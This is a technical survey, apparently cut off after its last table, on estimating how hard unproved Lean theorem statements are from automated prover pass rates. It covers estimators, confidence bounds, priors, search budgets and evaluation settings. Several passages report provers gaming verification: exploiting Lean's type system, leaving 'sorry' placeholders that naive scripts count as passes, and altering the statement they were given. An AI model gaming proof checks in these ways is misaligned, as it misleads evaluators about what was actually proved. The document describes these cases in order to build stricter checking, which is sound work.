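# Rating the difficulty of formal Lean statements from prover pass rates when no proof is known

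## What it means to rate a statement that has no known proof

A difficulty rating is a number meant to express how hard a mathematical statement is to prove. In computer-checked mathematics, people used to write most theorems together with their proofs, and the proof gave some idea of the work involved. Language models now write thousands of formal statements, most of them without proofs. To sort these statements by difficulty, researchers usually run automated theorem provers on each one and count the successes. How to interpret that count depends on what a proof checker does and on what one means by "difficult".

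### Statements, proofs and the checker

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in it, and the software checks the proofs. Most users build their proofs with tactics, small programs that fill in pieces of an argument. Nearly all mathematics in Lean builds on a single shared library, Mathlib. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that the library has 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, and 770 contributors. Mathlib defines terms that new statements use, such as "closure" or "integral", and contains facts that a new proof can cite in one line.

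A formal statement, in the sense used from here on, is a theorem written in Lean without its proof. Here is one, with the definition it needs:

```
import Mathlib

variable {X : Type*} [TopologicalSpace X]

def AlphaOpen (U : Set X) : Prop :=
  U ⊆ interior (closure (interior U))

theorem alphaOpen_inter {U V : Set X}
    (hU : AlphaOpen U) (hV : AlphaOpen V) :
    AlphaOpen (U ∩ V) := by
  sorry
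```

In the definition, a set is α-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The theorem is that the intersection of two α-open sets is α-open. The last word, "sorry", takes the place of the proof. Lean processes the file with only one warning, that the declaration uses "sorry". The placeholder uses a special axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, can prove anything, so the absence of an error is not evidence that the theorem is true.

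At this point Lean has checked only that the text parses, that every name in it is defined in the file or Mathlib, and that the whole expression is a proposition, so it could have a proof. These checks don't show whether a proof exists or how long it would be. This particular statement is true, and mathematicians published a proof long ago. Lean prints the same warning when "α-open" is weakened to "semi-open" (the set need only lie inside the closure of its interior), but that version is false: the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open, and they meet in a single point, which is not semi-open.

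Lean checks a supplied proof in two stages. The elaborator translates the user's text, including any tactics, into a fully explicit term of Lean's core logic. The kernel, a small type checker, then verifies that this term is a proof of the statement. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel does not perform unification, the matching of expressions with gaps in them, because the elaborator has already done it. This leaves the kernel nothing to guess, so the amount of computation it needs depends on the term, regardless of how long anyone took to find it.

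Finding the term is harder. At every step a prover has to pick a tactic and often a lemma from a very large library, and the choices multiply with the length of the proof. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that the search for an object of a given type, which includes theorem proving as a special case, is undecidable in general, so no method can settle every case. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give rough costs for producing statements and proving them in *MathlibLemma*. They spent about $200 in model fees to produce 4,028 well-formed statements that a standard tactic could not prove, or about five cents each. They spent roughly another $500 on proving attempts, not counting the open models they ran on their own hardware, and obtained 1,506 proofs at about 33 cents each. The other 2,522 statements still had no proof.

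The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and Lean's kernel checks only the proof. The same chapter classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious code and describes stricter checks for them, such as listing every axiom a proof relies on. In *LeanAgent*, Kumarappan, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) report that their prover obtained seven of its theorems through exploits in Lean's type system. A count of successes is therefore only as reliable as the screening of the proofs, and Liu and colleagues discard any candidate that contains "sorry" or declares its own axiom.

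### Where unproved statements come from

Many machine-written statements are competition problems that a model has translated from English into Lean. Others are variations on theorems already in Mathlib. Conjecturing models can go further from human sources. Poesia and colleagues, for example, built an agent that starts with only the axioms of a domain and a randomly initialised language model. The agent constrains the model's output so that every sample is a well-formed proposition.

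*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated new statements by varying existing ones. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a Mathlib file and asked for as many new theorems as possible, similar to those in the file and without proofs. A script then added the imports and background declarations, which models tend to get wrong. Lean had to accept each candidate with `sorry` in place of a proof. Then two commands had to fail to prove it: `exact?`, which looks for an existing theorem that settles the goal at once, and `aesop`, a general proof-search tactic. Statements that were valid and new went back to the model for another round, up to fifteen rounds per file.

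The pipeline produced 12,289 statements from 40 files. Of these, 10,950 were well formed, 4,130 of those were also new, and `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones. This last filter is a crude difficulty rating, with one prover, one attempt and two possible grades. It cannot separate hard theorems from false statements, and Onda and colleagues describe the truth of a statement on which both tools fail as undetermined.

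They also ran a much larger test on 192 conjectures about interiors and closures, without first removing the false ones. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, attempted each conjecture 128 times. Of the 24,576 attempts, 2,285 succeeded, all of them on just 47 of the conjectures. The success counts offer a basis for ranking those 47, but all 128 attempts failed on each of the other 145.

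### Three meanings of "difficult"

Difficulty can be treated as a property of the statement itself, and the natural measure is the length of its shortest proof. Once the logic, library and unit of counting are fixed, this length doesn't depend on anyone's skill. A different library can change it, since adding the right lemma to Mathlib may shorten a page of argument to a line. The greater problem is that no general method can compute it. If a program could take any statement and return an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof, should one exist, then checking the finitely many texts up to that length would decide whether the statement has a proof. That problem is undecidable, so no such program can exist. The theory of proof complexity studies how long proofs must be, but, as *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) observes,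 it explains hardness in the worst case, whereas modern provers learn from and are applied to a biased selection of benchmarks and library theorems. Worst-case results give little help in rating a particular statement.

Difficulty can also mean the effort a human needs, which is probably what most people have in mind when they call a theorem hard. It matches formal difficulty imperfectly. *MathAdv* (2026), a study of how provers succeed and fail, found problems that look difficult in ordinary mathematical language but become simple once the formal definitions are unfolded, so that a suitable example and a few basic checks finish the proof. Steps that seem obvious can also be hard to formalize. Liu and colleagues recall that in Terence Tao's project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, the mathematically interesting parts went comparatively smoothly and the "technical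 obvious steps" took longest. Human effort on paper and human effort in Lean are therefore different quantities, and data on both are hard to collect. Liu and colleagues asked experts to try only 138 of their unsolved statements.

The remaining sense is the chance that given provers succeed, which is what pass rates measure. A prover here is any system that takes a statement and outputs a candidate proof for Lean to accept or reject. An attempt is one run of the prover under fixed settings, and the pass rate is the probability that a single attempt yields an accepted proof. (The related pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts does.) *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) writes this probability as r(T) for a statement T. It is zero for a false statement, provided the checking is sound, and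 nearly zero for a true statement that is far too hard for the prover.

Difficulty in this sense depends on both the statement and the prover. Liu and colleagues sorted their 4,028 statements by field and gave each model an initial try and up to two repairs. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised for Lean, proved 11.2% of the statements from applied fields such as advanced probability and 8.2% of those from abstract fields such as category theory. GPT-5.1 with a low reasoning setting proved 15.3% of the applied statements and 18.6% of the abstract ones. The abstract statements were therefore harder than the applied ones for Goedel-Prover-V2 but easier for GPT-5.1. Training also changes pass rates. Onda and colleagues saw successful attempts rise from 2,285 to 3,657 after ten passes of reinforcement learning on their 192 conjectures. Any rating based on pass rates is therefore relative to a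 date and to a panel, meaning a fixed set of provers with their settings and budgets.

### What disappears along with the proof

Researchers who have proofs rarely use prover runs to grade difficulty, because measuring the proof is quicker. *FormalML* (2025), a benchmark of 4,937 theorems extracted from longer Lean proofs, sets its difficulty levels at proof lengths of one, three and five. Kasaura and colleagues count the characters in the Lean proof, citing earlier findings that longer proofs tend to be harder. They note that they mean difficulty in Lean, which need not match difficulty in natural language. Poesia and colleagues use the likelihood that their current model assigns to the proof it found, and count less likely proofs as harder. This measure correlates with the number of search iterations the system needed.

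Each of these measures takes a proof as its input, so without one there is no length, number of steps or likelihood to compute. Kumarappan and colleagues define the complexity of a theorem as e^S, where S is the number of steps in its proof, and assign infinite complexity to any theorem whose proof is "sorry". Their system then proved 155 of these theorems, including 21 of 29 in the repository that accompanies a Lean textbook and 1 of 37 in the repository for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The infinite rating had not distinguished textbook exercises from research mathematics, and it took actual proof attempts, limited to ten minutes each, to do so.

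Pass rates are useful because they need no proof in advance and can distinguish between statements that the older measures can't rate. But they measure how some provers perform rather than a property of a proof.

### What a rating is for

How accurate a rating has to be depends on its use. A coarse grade can be enough for assembling a test. *FVSpec* (2026) turns property-based tests, which check a stated property of a program on many generated inputs, into Lean challenges, and grades each one easy or hard by asking a small language model whether an agent could finish the proofs. Three frontier models later solved, on average, 70% of a sample of 100 easy items and 49% of a sample of 100 hard ones. Such grades are good enough for making the second half of a test harder than the first, but not for finding statements that a given prover solves about half the time, since many items could be misgraded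 even with a 21-point gap between the group averages.

If two provers attempt the same statements under the same budget, we can compare them by counting successes. Ratings are unnecessary, except perhaps to drop statements that both always prove or neither ever does. When the provers have attempted different statements, the comparison depends entirely on the ratings. Overrating one prover's statements would make its score look better than it should. The ratings therefore have to capture how far apart the statements are in difficulty, as well as their order.

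Training needs much less precision. The reinforcement learning method in Onda and colleagues scores each attempt against other attempts on the same statement, so the prover learns nothing from a statement on which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The trainer needs to know which statements fall in between. Kumarappan and colleagues order their training material with just three bands, cut at the 33rd and 67th percentiles. (Their exponential makes practically no difference here, because percentiles depend on order and e^S preserves the order of S.) But a training rating has to change as the prover improves. Poesia and colleagues, whose agent aims for conjectures that are hard but provable, call that a moving target, since the agent improves as it trains. A rating for a public benchmark should instead stay fixed, at least for as long as people compare results on it.

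These differences affect how many proof attempts are needed. A training filter can stop after one success and one failure on a statement. Placing the same statement on a scale that supports comparisons between test sets requires estimating its pass rate, which takes many more attempts.

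## Estimating one prover's pass rate on one statement

Provers built on language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prover can prove a statement on one attempt and fail on the next. If n independent attempts produce c accepted proofs, the simplest estimate of the pass rate p is c/n. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) uses this ratio to score how difficult each benchmark question is for one target model, rather than for a pool of models. It computes the ratio from 50 answers per question.

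The ratio c/n is informative only if the attempts can differ. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so every attempt gives essentially the same output and c/n is either 0 or 1. Greedy decoding can also shift average scores. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, with greedy decoding and 29.0% over 50 random samples.

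With random sampling, the observed pass rate c/n typically differs from the true pass rate p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 128 attempts, that is 4.4 percentage points when p is 50% and 1.2 points when p is 2%. The relative error is largest for hard statements, since 1.2 points is more than half of a 2% pass rate.

### From a success count to pass@k

Papers on Lean provers mostly report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rather than p, the pass rate itself. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this formula excludes methods in which one attempt builds on the last, such as repairing a proof after reading Lean's error messages. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a Lean benchmark for applied mathematics,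 uses the same notation in its repair setting, where "Pass@32" means success within 32 turns of a single repair process, so readers can't always tell from the notation whether the attempts were independent. Liu and colleagues use separate names, Pass@16 for independent attempts and Success@K for repair.

Since p is unknown, the obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put c/n in its place. This is the plug-in estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that it is too low on average. They were testing Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, with 200 samples on each of 164 Python problems, and they proposed a different estimator:

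```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The n attempts contain C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of those groups consist entirely of failures. The fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of groups in which every attempt failed. Any particular group consists of k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of all-failure groups is also (1 − p)^k, because overlap between groups doesn't change the expected value of an average. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives an estimator whose expected value is exactly pass@k. It needs n to be at least k.

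Suppose a prover succeeds on 3 of 128 attempts and we want to estimate pass@32. The chance that a random group of 32 attempts misses all three successes is (96/128) × (95/127) × (94/126), or about 0.42, so the estimate is 0.58. The plug-in estimate is 1 − (125/128)^32, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues explain that the plug-in estimate is lower because it in effect draws attempts with replacement. Some attempts are then drawn more than once, so 32 draws from 128 contain only about 28 different attempts on average and are less likely to include a success.

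For fixed n and k, the pass@k estimate tells us nothing about a statement's difficulty beyond the success count c, because it ranks statements in the same order as c, except that it creates ties among the easy ones. At n = 128 and k = 32, every statement with 97 or more successes gets an estimate of 1. Chen and colleagues print three Python problems on which Codex had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@100 is 1.00 for both of the first two, despite their quite different difficulty, and 0.39 for the third. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a counterpart, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which spreads out the scores of easy problems and brings those of hard ones closer together. It makes sense to publish c and n, since anyone can compute either measure from them.

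### How much a count leaves open

The difference between 0.58 and 0.53 is much smaller than the sampling error. With 3 successes in 128 attempts, an exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 0.5% to 6.7%, which corresponds to a pass@32 between 14% and 89%. An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions, but any one estimate can be far off.

When no attempt succeeds, c/n is 0 and so is the usual standard error, which would suggest certainty. An upper bound can instead be calculated directly. All 128 attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^128, which drops to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 2.3%. Higher pass rates would make 128 failures even less likely, so 2.3% is a 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) A statement with a pass rate of 1% has a 28% chance of remaining unproved after 128 attempts, but 300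 attempts would prove it with 95% probability. In Onda and colleagues' work, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed every attempt on 145 conjectures, and the 2.3% bound applies to each of them. Some of those conjectures may be false, but no number of failed attempts can establish that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts per statement.

Many evaluations make far fewer attempts. *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science* (2025) calls 16 attempts the common practice for formal benchmarks, and 16 failures leave an upper bound of 17% on the pass rate. Two of the provers tested there, Goedel-Prover-SFT and Leanabell-Prover, solved none of its 200 theorems. Each prover's average pass rate over the 200 theorems is therefore very likely below 0.1%. But the average could be that low even if one theorem had a pass rate of 17% and the other 199 had a pass rate of zero, so the upper bound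 for any particular theorem is still 17%.

Results from larger runs confirm that a prover often proves a statement after failing all its early attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports on a prover that writes each proof without building on earlier failures. On PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from an American undergraduate competition, it solved 48 problems with 32 attempts each and 93 with 2,048. At least 45 problems therefore went unsolved with 32 attempts but were solved with 2,048.

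A very low pass rate can also indicate a faulty question. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 school-level word problems on which Llama 3.1 70B was almost always marked wrong but mostly gave the same answer, and found that 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous. This check doesn't carry over directly to Lean, because failed proofs have no final answers to compare.

### Adding prior information

Bayesian methods replace the bare ratio with a probability distribution over p. The usual starting point is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), in which α and β act like imaginary earlier successes and failures. After c successes in n attempts it becomes Beta(α + c, β + n − c), with mean (α + c)/(α + β + n). The result depends on the starting values, as these calculations show:

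| Prior | Estimated pass rate after 0 of 128 | After 3 of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.77% | 3.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.39% | 2.7% |
| Matched to the 192 conjectures, Beta(0.037, 0.36) | 0.03% | 2.4% |

The uniform prior treats all pass rates as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, a standard default, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. The values in the last row reproduce two results from Onda and colleagues' test, in which 9.3% of all attempts succeeded and 145 of the 192 conjectures had no success. After three successes, the priors give roughly similar estimates. After none, the highest estimate is more than 25 times the lowest, because a run of failures limits how high the pass rate is likely to be but not how low. A published estimate for an unsolved statement should therefore include the prior used. The matched prior is probably the most realistic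 of the three for those conjectures, but it spreads probability over small positive pass rates, even though a false statement has a pass rate of exactly zero.

Recent work has mostly applied Bayesian methods to ranking models. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose reporting the average pass rate over a test with a credible interval, the Bayesian equivalent of a confidence interval. They had eleven models answer the questions of four mathematics contests 80 times each, then measured how many trials the ranking needed to settle into its final order. Their method took about 44 trials on average on one contest, HMMT'25, and 27 on another, BrUMO'25, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. With a uniform prior, however, their ranking is the same as ranking by average accuracy. The advantage over pass@k in these tests therefore comes from averaging all the trials,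 and the Bayesian part adds the intervals.

If every statement gets the same number of attempts and the same prior, Bayesian estimates rank the statements in the same order as the raw pass rate c/n. They matter more when the numbers of attempts differ. With a uniform prior, a statement with 0 successes in 16 attempts gets an estimate of 5.6%, and one with 0 in 128 gets 0.77%, although c/n is zero for both.

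Intervals also show how coarse a ranking of statements is. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a difference when two intervals overlap. With a uniform prior, the 95% intervals for 3 and 10 successes in 128 attempts are roughly 0.9–6.6% and 4.3–13.8%, so by this rule the two statements are tied. The rule may be too strict for a rough sorting, since the probability that the statement with 10 successes has the higher pass rate is about 97%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the distribution over p for a single question can be converted directly into error bars for pass@k.

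### Why a benchmark's average curve doesn't rate its statements

Published results rarely give success counts for each statement. They usually give pass@k averaged over a benchmark, sometimes for many values of k. These averages can be badly wrong as estimates for individual statements. *ProofGap* (2026) tests provers on 26,116 single steps taken from mathematical solutions. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had an average pass@1 of 26.6%. If every step had that pass rate, eight attempts would solve 92% of them. The measured pass@8 was 35.4%, so few steps can have had a pass rate near the average. About 65% of the steps had no proof after eight attempts, and on the rest roughly three attempts in four succeeded.

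More generally, swapping the pass rates of any two statements doesn't change the average curve. The curve can therefore show how difficulty is spread over a collection, but not where a given statement falls within that spread.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, grows with the number of samples. It drew 10,000 samples per problem from two general-purpose models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Its Lean problems were 130 formalized competition exercises from the miniF2F benchmark. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew from 1 to 10,000. With enough samples, both models exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score on the Lean problems, though GPT-4o was a stronger model at the time. On informal mathematics problems, coverage for the 8B model rose from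 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000.

Brown and colleagues found that, for many of the curves, the logarithm of coverage was roughly a power of the number of samples. On one problem, though, the probability of failing k times is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how averaging these exponentials across problems can give a power law.

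The power law comes from the very hard problems. If pass rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability of failing k times is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1), a power law. As k grows, the average depends increasingly on the hardest problems. After 100 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of 50% has almost certainly been solved, and almost all the remaining failures come from problems with pass rates of a few percent or less. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of pass rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). They checked this on Brown and colleagues' samples for 128 informal mathematics problems, and on attempts to make chatbots answer 159 harmful prompts. Failures fell exponentially on each individual problem or prompt, as predicted. One chatbot,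 Llama 3 8B, answered every harmful prompt within the budget of attempts. It had no group of very hard prompts, and its average showed no power law.

It is less clear how well this applies to Lean. Brown and colleagues say the fit was inexact, most noticeably on miniF2F, and Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on other data. False statements in machine-written collections are a further complication, because they fail at every k and the average therefore levels off below 100%.

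Kazdan and colleagues use the spread of pass rates to forecast the average at large k from few samples. They fit a beta distribution to the success counts of the whole benchmark and direct new attempts to the hardest problems, which determine the average at large k. Their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most attempts to problems with a pass rate near 1/(2k). But their model assumes that every pass rate is above zero. In a collection with many false statements, favouring the hardest problems would presumably use much of the budget on statements that have no proof. Even with a good forecast of the average, the estimate for each unsolved statement would still rest on only its own count and a prior.

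### What counts as a success

All these formulas take c as given, but c depends on what the evaluator accepts. Lean only warns about "sorry", so a script that checks only for errors will count unfinished proofs as passes. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, measured the effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A language model proposed up to eight answers per problem, and software turned each answer into a Lean statement asserting that it was correct. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then made one greedy attempt at each statement. It appeared to pass 15.1% of the statements, but only 7.3% after Feng and Shi removed proofs that still contained "sorry". Kimina-Prover produced no such proofs and passed 6.5%, so the uncorrected count makes DeepSeek-Prover-V2 look more than twice as strong as Kimina-Prover when their corrected pass rates are close.

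The percentages are low partly because most of the proposed answers were wrong. On the statements with the correct answer, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 completed 31.4%.

Searching the text for "sorry" removes most unfinished proofs but misses those that use an equivalent, such as the tactic `admit`. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) is stricter. It requires that the file compile cleanly, that the theorem be the one originally given, and that Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof contain none beyond three standard ones. The axiom check also catches the equivalents, because they rely on the same axiom as "sorry".

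Requiring a prover to keep the original theorem can also lower its pass rate. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) found that a small Kimina prover, used without further training, often altered the statement it was given, and its pass rate was only 8.1%. Rejecting altered statements is right, since a prover could otherwise substitute an easier theorem, but it means that a low pass rate can partly reflect copying errors rather than difficult mathematics.

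### The settings behind a pass rate

A pass rate also depends on how the evaluator runs the prover, including the temperature, which controls how random the output is. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best average pass@1 and 0.8 the best average pass@100. Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which helps when only one has to work. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 must therefore have lowered the pass rate on some problems and raised it on others. Temperature can thus change the relative difficulty of two statements, and no value is neutral.

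The token limit caps the length of each attempt. Brown and colleagues allowed 200 tokens for a Lean proof. Under that limit, a statement whose shortest proof takes 300 tokens has a pass rate of exactly zero, however skilled the prover is. *MechGeo* (2026), a study of Euclidean geometry in Lean, allowed Goedel-Prover-V2-8B up to 16,384 tokens.

Time limits work similarly, but what they limit varies. Brown and colleagues stopped any single tactic after 10 seconds, Feng and Shi gave Lean 60 seconds per statement, and *MerLean-Prover* allows four hours for the whole search on a problem. A time limit also makes the result depend on the computer's speed.

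The versions of Lean and Mathlib also need to be held constant. Brown and colleagues used Lean 4.3.0-rc2, and *MechGeo* used Lean 4.27.0. Mathlib's maintainers add and rename lemmas between versions, and renaming breaks proofs that cite the old names. The prompt matters too. Brown and colleagues replaced theorem names with neutral labels, in case a name gave away how to prove the theorem.

With an open model, an evaluator can record all of this and someone else can repeat the run, which is harder with a commercial model accessed through an online service. *MechGeo* also tested an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and left its temperature and thinking budget at the provider's defaults, which the provider may change at any time.

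## Search budgets and the cost of a first proof

Another way to measure difficulty is by how much search a prover needs to find its first accepted proof, counted in attempts, generated tokens, calls to Lean or hours. Unlike a pass rate, this measure still makes sense for an agent that works on a statement for two hours, revising as it goes, instead of making independent attempts. But when a prover exhausts its search budget without a proof, the evaluator learns only that the amount needed is larger than the budget.

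### From a pass rate to a cost

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − p)^(k − 1) × p. The mean number of attempts is 1/p. The median is about ln 2/p, or 0.69/p, because the chance that the first k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, drops to one half at about that point. A statement with a pass rate of 2% therefore takes 50 attempts on average, but half of all searches finish within about 35. The mean is higher because of the long searches, with one in ten needing more than 114 attempts.

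The mean number of attempts needed to find a first proof ranks statements by difficulty exactly as the pass rate does. The evaluator can stop searching at the first proof, but a single search gives an unreliable estimate of the mean. For a statement with a 2% pass rate, the standard deviation is 49.5 attempts, almost as large as the mean of 50. Converting the number of attempts back into a pass rate also adds a bias. If the first proof comes on attempt N, the estimate 1/N averages about 8% for this statement instead of 2%.

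Tokens and hours add information to the pass rate because attempts differ in length, so two statements with the same pass rate can take quite different amounts of computation to prove. The expected number of tokens or hours to a first proof is the average per attempt, failures included, divided by the pass rate p. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports an average of 18,742 generated tokens per attempt on PutnamBench. At that length, a problem with a 2% pass rate would take about 940,000 tokens on average.

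### Failures at the limit

Statisticians call a result censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit. A search that stops after 128 attempts without a proof is censored at 128. Suppose an evaluator runs three separate searches on one statement. The first finds a proof on attempt 20, the second finds one on attempt 60, and the third stops at 128 without a proof. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the pass rate is the number of proofs divided by the total number of attempts, which is 2/208, or slightly under 1%. At that rate, a first proof takes 104 attempts on average. Dropping the third search underestimates this average at 40 attempts, and counting it as a success on attempt 128 underestimates it at 69.

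That calculation assumes the same chance of success on every attempt. A survival curve, which plots the share of searches that still have no proof after using a given amount of budget, doesn't need this assumption. If all searches have the same limit, the curve is one minus the average pass@k curve. If the limits differ, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It starts the curve at 1 and, each time a search succeeds, multiplies it by the fraction of the searches still running that did not succeed at that point. A search that hits its limit counts as running until then and is excluded afterwards.

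In an example with ten statements and one search each, four searches succeed, on attempts 3, 10, 40 and 100. Two others stop at their limit of 32 attempts without a proof, and the remaining four run to 128 without one. The estimated share of statements still unproved falls to 9/10 at attempt 3 and 8/10 at attempt 10. The two short searches then drop out, leaving six, so the success at attempt 40 multiplies the estimate by 5/6 and the one at attempt 100 multiplies it by 4/5. The result is 53%, compared with 60% if the two short searches are assumed to keep failing up to 128. Since the estimate never falls to one half, the median number of attempts to a first proof is above 128. The mean depends on what happens after attempt 128, which these searches don't measure.

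The method requires that the reason for stopping a search is unrelated to the statement's difficulty. If an operator abandons searches that look hopeless, the remaining ones are easier than average and the curve falls too fast. The same happens when an agent gives up on its own.

### What more attempts buy

Extra attempts bring diminishing returns, as *Pythagoras-Prover* shows. On PutnamBench's 672 problems, doubling its prover's attempts per problem from 32 to 64 added 11 solved problems (from 48 to 59), while doubling them from 1,024 to 2,048 added 5 (from 88 to 93).

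The number of tokens needed for each extra solution rises much faster than these counts suggest, because the unsolved problems use up attempts too. If every attempt is of average length and the evaluator sets solved problems aside after each stage, the first 48 solutions take about 8 million tokens each. The next 11 take about 34 million each, the following 29 about 380 million, and the last 5 about 2.2 billion. It therefore makes sense to space budgets by factors of two or ten and to rate token use on a logarithmic scale. The difference between 1,500 and 1,600 attempts is well within the noise of a single search.

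A successful proof helps rate a statement's difficulty only if we know how much compute it took. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 331 PutnamBench problems, many more than Pythagoras-Prover, but *Pythagoras-Prover* describes Seed-Prover's computing budget as unclear. Those solutions show that the statements are provable, but not how much compute a proof requires.

### The bottom of the ladder

When extra attempts bring so little, the money may be better spent on a different kind of prover. An evaluator could order the methods by cost: standard tactics, a small prover, a large prover, a repair loop that uses error messages, and an agent with tools. The evaluator tries every statement with the cheapest method and passes only the unsolved ones to the next. A statement's rating is the first method that proves it.

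The steps in *ProofGap* are a good test of the lower rungs. Each has a Lean-verified reference proof that the provers don't see, so a prover can't fail because the statement is false. Eight standard tactics together closed 11.20% of the 26,116 steps. `aesop` alone closed 9.67%, and each of the others closed less than 3%.

The next prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, proved 35.4% of all the steps in eight attempts. Of the 23,191 steps that the tactics had left open, it proved 18.61% in one attempt and 27.48% in eight. These figures imply that it missed about 60 of the steps that a tactic closes immediately, so an evaluator who skipped the tactics would overrate the difficulty of those steps.

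The same prover did far worse on the full theorems the steps came from, proving 2.17% of them in one attempt and 4.28% in eight. A step is easier partly because the prover may assume everything the textbook solution established before it. Splitting a proof into steps also increases the total search budget. An exercise has 8.66 steps on average, so eight attempts at each step add up to about 69 per exercise, compared with eight for the whole theorem.

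Moving to a larger model mattered more than multiplying the attempts by eight. On a balanced sample of 280 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 79.29% in a single attempt, while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 39.29% in eight. But which model does better can depend on the kind of statement. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose open model, proved 65.00% of the same steps in eight attempts. Yet it proved only 9 of the 280 parent theorems, while the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 20. The limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may have lowered the pass rates of models that write long responses.

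Chance also affects a statement's rating. With eight attempts, a statement with a 2% pass rate has a 15% chance of being proved and otherwise moves up a rung. If the rungs are close together, statements will therefore often end up on the wrong one, and repeating the whole procedure would change some ratings.

### Repair loops

A repair loop returns Lean's error messages to the prover and asks for a corrected proof. In the main test by Liu and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B could write at most three proofs per statement, counting repairs, and it proved 17.70% of the 4,028 statements. In a separate test, the smaller Goedel-Prover-V2-8B made 16 independent attempts at each statement and proved 13 statements, or 0.32%.

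A budget of sixteen independent attempts is hard to compare with one of three rounds of repair, because the prover has different information in each. Every independent attempt starts from the statement alone, so the prover can cite the same nonexistent lemma sixteen times. A repair starts from the failed proof and Lean's error message, so the chance of success changes from one round to the next.

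The 55-fold gap doesn't measure the value of repair, because the two models also differ in size. Liu and colleagues caution against a direct comparison for this reason. Size and repair together may not explain the gap either. In the miniF2F results that *Pythagoras-Prover* collects, the 8B model scores 84.6% with 32 attempts and the 32B model 88.1%, and self-correction adds about two points to each. Both models prove most of miniF2F, which leaves little room for a difference between their scores. But the 8B model proved only 1 of the 1,809 statements from foundational fields, surprisingly few given that it closed a quarter of the textbook steps in one attempt. One possible cause is a problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers.

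PutnamBench offers a cleaner comparison. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 43 problems with 32 plain attempts and 57 with 32 self-correcting ones. However, a self-correcting attempt has three rounds, so the second figure can involve three times as many generated proofs. Later rounds also have to process the earlier proofs and error messages. *Pythagoras-Prover* estimates this extra work with a measure it calls effective token complexity. For an input of m tokens and an output of a tokens, it is

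```
m × a + a × (a + 1) / 2
```

This is roughly the number of pairs of tokens that the model has to compare, since each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The measure ignores model size and isn't a running time. Applied to two runs with nearly equal results, 86 solved problems for Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair and 88 for Pythagoras-Prover with independent restarts, it gives a different picture from the simpler units:

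| Budget per problem | Goedel-Prover-V2, repair | Pythagoras-Prover, restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 184 | 1,024 |
| Generated proofs | 552 | 1,024 |
| Generated tokens | 11.7 million | 19.2 million |
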